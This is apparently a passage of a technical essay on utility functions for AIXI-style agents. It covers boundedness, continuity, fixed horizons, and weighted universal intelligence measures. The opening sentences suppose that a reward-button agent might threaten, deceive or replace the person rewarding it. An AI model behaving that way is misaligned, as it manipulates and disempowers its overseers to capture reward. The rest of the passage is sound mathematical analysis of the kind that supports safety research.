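*Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) proposes a utility function for AIXI, mainly for safety. If a person rewards an agent by pressing a button, a clever agent might threaten or deceive that person, or replace them with someone more compliant. A utility function could instead value the outcome that the person was supposed to reward. Such a function is harder to design because someone has to describe the desired outcome in advance.

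Heinisch points out that expected utility is always finite if the agent has finitely many possible perceptions and a finite horizon. For example, three actions, two perceptions and ten cycles give 6^10 (about 60 million) possible histories. One of them must have the highest utility, so the horizon itself imposes a bound. However, Heinisch calls the finite horizon a very problematic assumption.

For infinite utilities, she suggests Levi-Civita numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities and can be represented approximately on a computer. With them, one goal could matter infinitely more than another. But in a universal measure, a single environment with infinite stakes and an ordinary positive weight would then outweigh all the environments with finite stakes. Levi-Civita numbers also don't make an ordinary divergent sum converge. If infinitely many terms are at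 least 1 and none is negative, the sum still has no limit.

De Blanc suggests that a utility function no program can compute could also keep expected utility finite without a bound. His example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. This works if the weights fall quickly enough, but it fails with the universal weights. Some environments display a number N over and over. Most numbers with k binary digits have a complexity of about k or more, and each number's environment has a weight of at least a constant divided by k² × 2^k. There are 2^(k-1) numbers of this length, so together their environments contribute at least a constant divided by k to the expected utility. The sum of these contributions over all k is infinite.

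Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) simply assumes that utility is bounded. Its utility function depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so it can assign value to things the agent never observes. But a bound alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, and Mennen's example of this is nearly the same as the wait-or-claim environment.

One of Mennen's solutions is to choose a small margin and commit at the start to any policy whose expected utility is within that margin of the least upper bound. With a margin of 0.001, an agent in wait-or-claim could commit to claiming in any single cycle after the 1,000th. The commitment prevents it from putting off the claim again, but someone still has to choose the margin.

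### What continuity adds

Mennen's other solution is to require that utility be continuous, meaning that for every endless history and every margin, there is a cycle after which nothing that could still happen would change the utility by more than that margin. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for AIXI under a general form of this condition. Wait-or-claim isn't continuous, because however long an agent has waited, its utility could still end up at 0 or close to 1.

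Wyeth and Hutter don't separately require utility to be bounded, but continuity implies that it is. There must be some cycle N after which utility can vary by at most 0.01, whatever the history so far. Otherwise, there would be arbitrarily long histories after which utility could still vary by more than 0.01. Since each cycle has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, we could use those histories to build, step by step, an endless one in which utility could always still vary by more than 0.01, which continuity forbids. There are only finitely many histories of length N, and utility can vary by at most 0.01 after each, so utility is bounded.

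The same argument shows that the utility function has a fixed horizon. After cycle N, nothing that happens in any environment can change the utility by more than 0.01. If an environment delays a good outcome for a billion cycles, that outcome counts for very little unless N is also that large. Legg and Hutter's objection to fixed horizons therefore applies to any single continuous utility function, even one that doesn't discount rewards explicitly.

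An examiner may be able to calculate how long a test needs to run if a program can give upper and lower limits on the final utility from any partial history, and those limits converge on the exact value as the history grows. The examiner can then check all histories of one cycle, then two cycles, and so on, until the limits are within 0.01 of each other for every history of that length. The search always ends, although the number of histories may make it impractical. No such general procedure exists for Υ.

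A utility function must also give a value to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before that reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(-t). If a history gains no further value after it ends, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

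Wyeth and Hutter also consider a cautious rule that treats the missing future as unknown and assumes the worst possible continuation. In this example, the lowest possible reward is 1 per cycle, so the risky policy would be worth 4/3 and beat the safe one. If 0 were also a possible reward, the two rules would agree. Adding up rewards also assumes something about what an ending is worth. Alexander and Hutter note that an agent able to quit should never leave a slot machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that pays between −1 and 0.

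### Averaging over goals

A single utility function measures success at only one goal. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones, so that measuring intelligence doesn't require knowing what an agent wants. A comment on the post mentions a related measure by Ben Goertzel, which uses separate probability distributions for goals and environments.

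Even if each utility function has its own limit, the average needs a limit common to all of them. If, for each whole number j, the average includes a utility function that gives every history a utility of 2^j, it is infinite for the same reason that Υ was infinite with environments that gave a total reward of 2^j. Another commenter on the post warns that unbounded rewards might lead to comparisons between infinities.

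Long delays also return. A utility function can ignore the first 10^(10^10) cycles and assign utility only to what happens in the next hundred. This function has a short description, and it is continuous because its utility is settled once those hundred cycles are over. Each function has a fixed horizon, but there is no upper limit on these horizons.

The agent also has to find out which goal applies. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every utility function u has the same weight as its opposite, 1 − u. If the observations don't reveal which function is in use, an agent's expected utilities under the two sum to 1, so every agent gets the same average score, whether it is AIXI or an agent that never acts. With unequal weights, agents could score differently, but only because some goals happen to have shorter descriptions on the reference machine.

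The examiner therefore needs some way to tell the agent its goal, which is the problem that led Legg and Hutter to use rewards. The proposal can still separate goals from worlds.

The post also suggests updating the weights on data from our universe, so that the measure concentrates on worlds like ours. That would make it more relevant to real agents but wouldn't remove the need for a bound, because de Blanc proved that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many of the environments that cause expected utility to diverge.

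### Changing the weights

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* keeps rewards but allows any non-negative weights that give every agent a finite score. The paper calls the result a weighted intelligence measure. A designer could use the universal weights or put all the weight on chess, in which case the measure would test only skill at chess. Despite this freedom, the paper keeps the bound, requiring every agent's value in each environment to exist and lie between −1 and 1.

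Requiring only that a value exist for every agent, including agents that randomise, would still limit the values possible in each environment, at least when rewards are never negative. Suppose an agent that claims its reward in cycle n receives 1 per cycle for the next n cycles. Any agent that claims at a fixed time has a finite value. But an agent could claim in cycle 2 with probability 1/2, cycle 4 with probability 1/4, cycle 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to its expected total reward, so the total is infinite and the environment fails the requirement.

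Each environment would then have its own limit. A designer could keep the overall score finite by dividing each environment's universal weight by that limit. For an agent that acts the same way when all its rewards shrink in proportion, this has the same effect as keeping the weight and dividing the rewards. The designer would still be imposing a common bound, but through the weights instead of the rewards.

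With negative rewards, limiting only the final value also lets the weighted average of the running totals keep growing in the long run, even if every agent's final value is 0. For example, suppose that for each j from 1 upwards, an environment with weight 1/(j(j+1)) gives 1 for 2^j cycles, then −1 for 2^j cycles, then 0 forever. The weights add up to 1, and every agent's final value is 0 in every environment. But the weighted average of the running totals is 102.4 after 1,024 cycles and about 52,000 after about a million.

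The paper's stronger condition excludes these environments by requiring the expected running total to stay between −1 and 1 at every point. If the weights also add up to 1, there is a single bounded environment in which every agent's value equals its score on the whole measure. This environment behaves as if someone had drawn one of the infinitely many original environments at random and hidden the choice from the agent.

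Even the stronger condition allows an environment to give no reward for a billion cycles and then a reward of 1. A designer who assigns weights by hand can exclude such environments, but must then decide how long a delay is too long.
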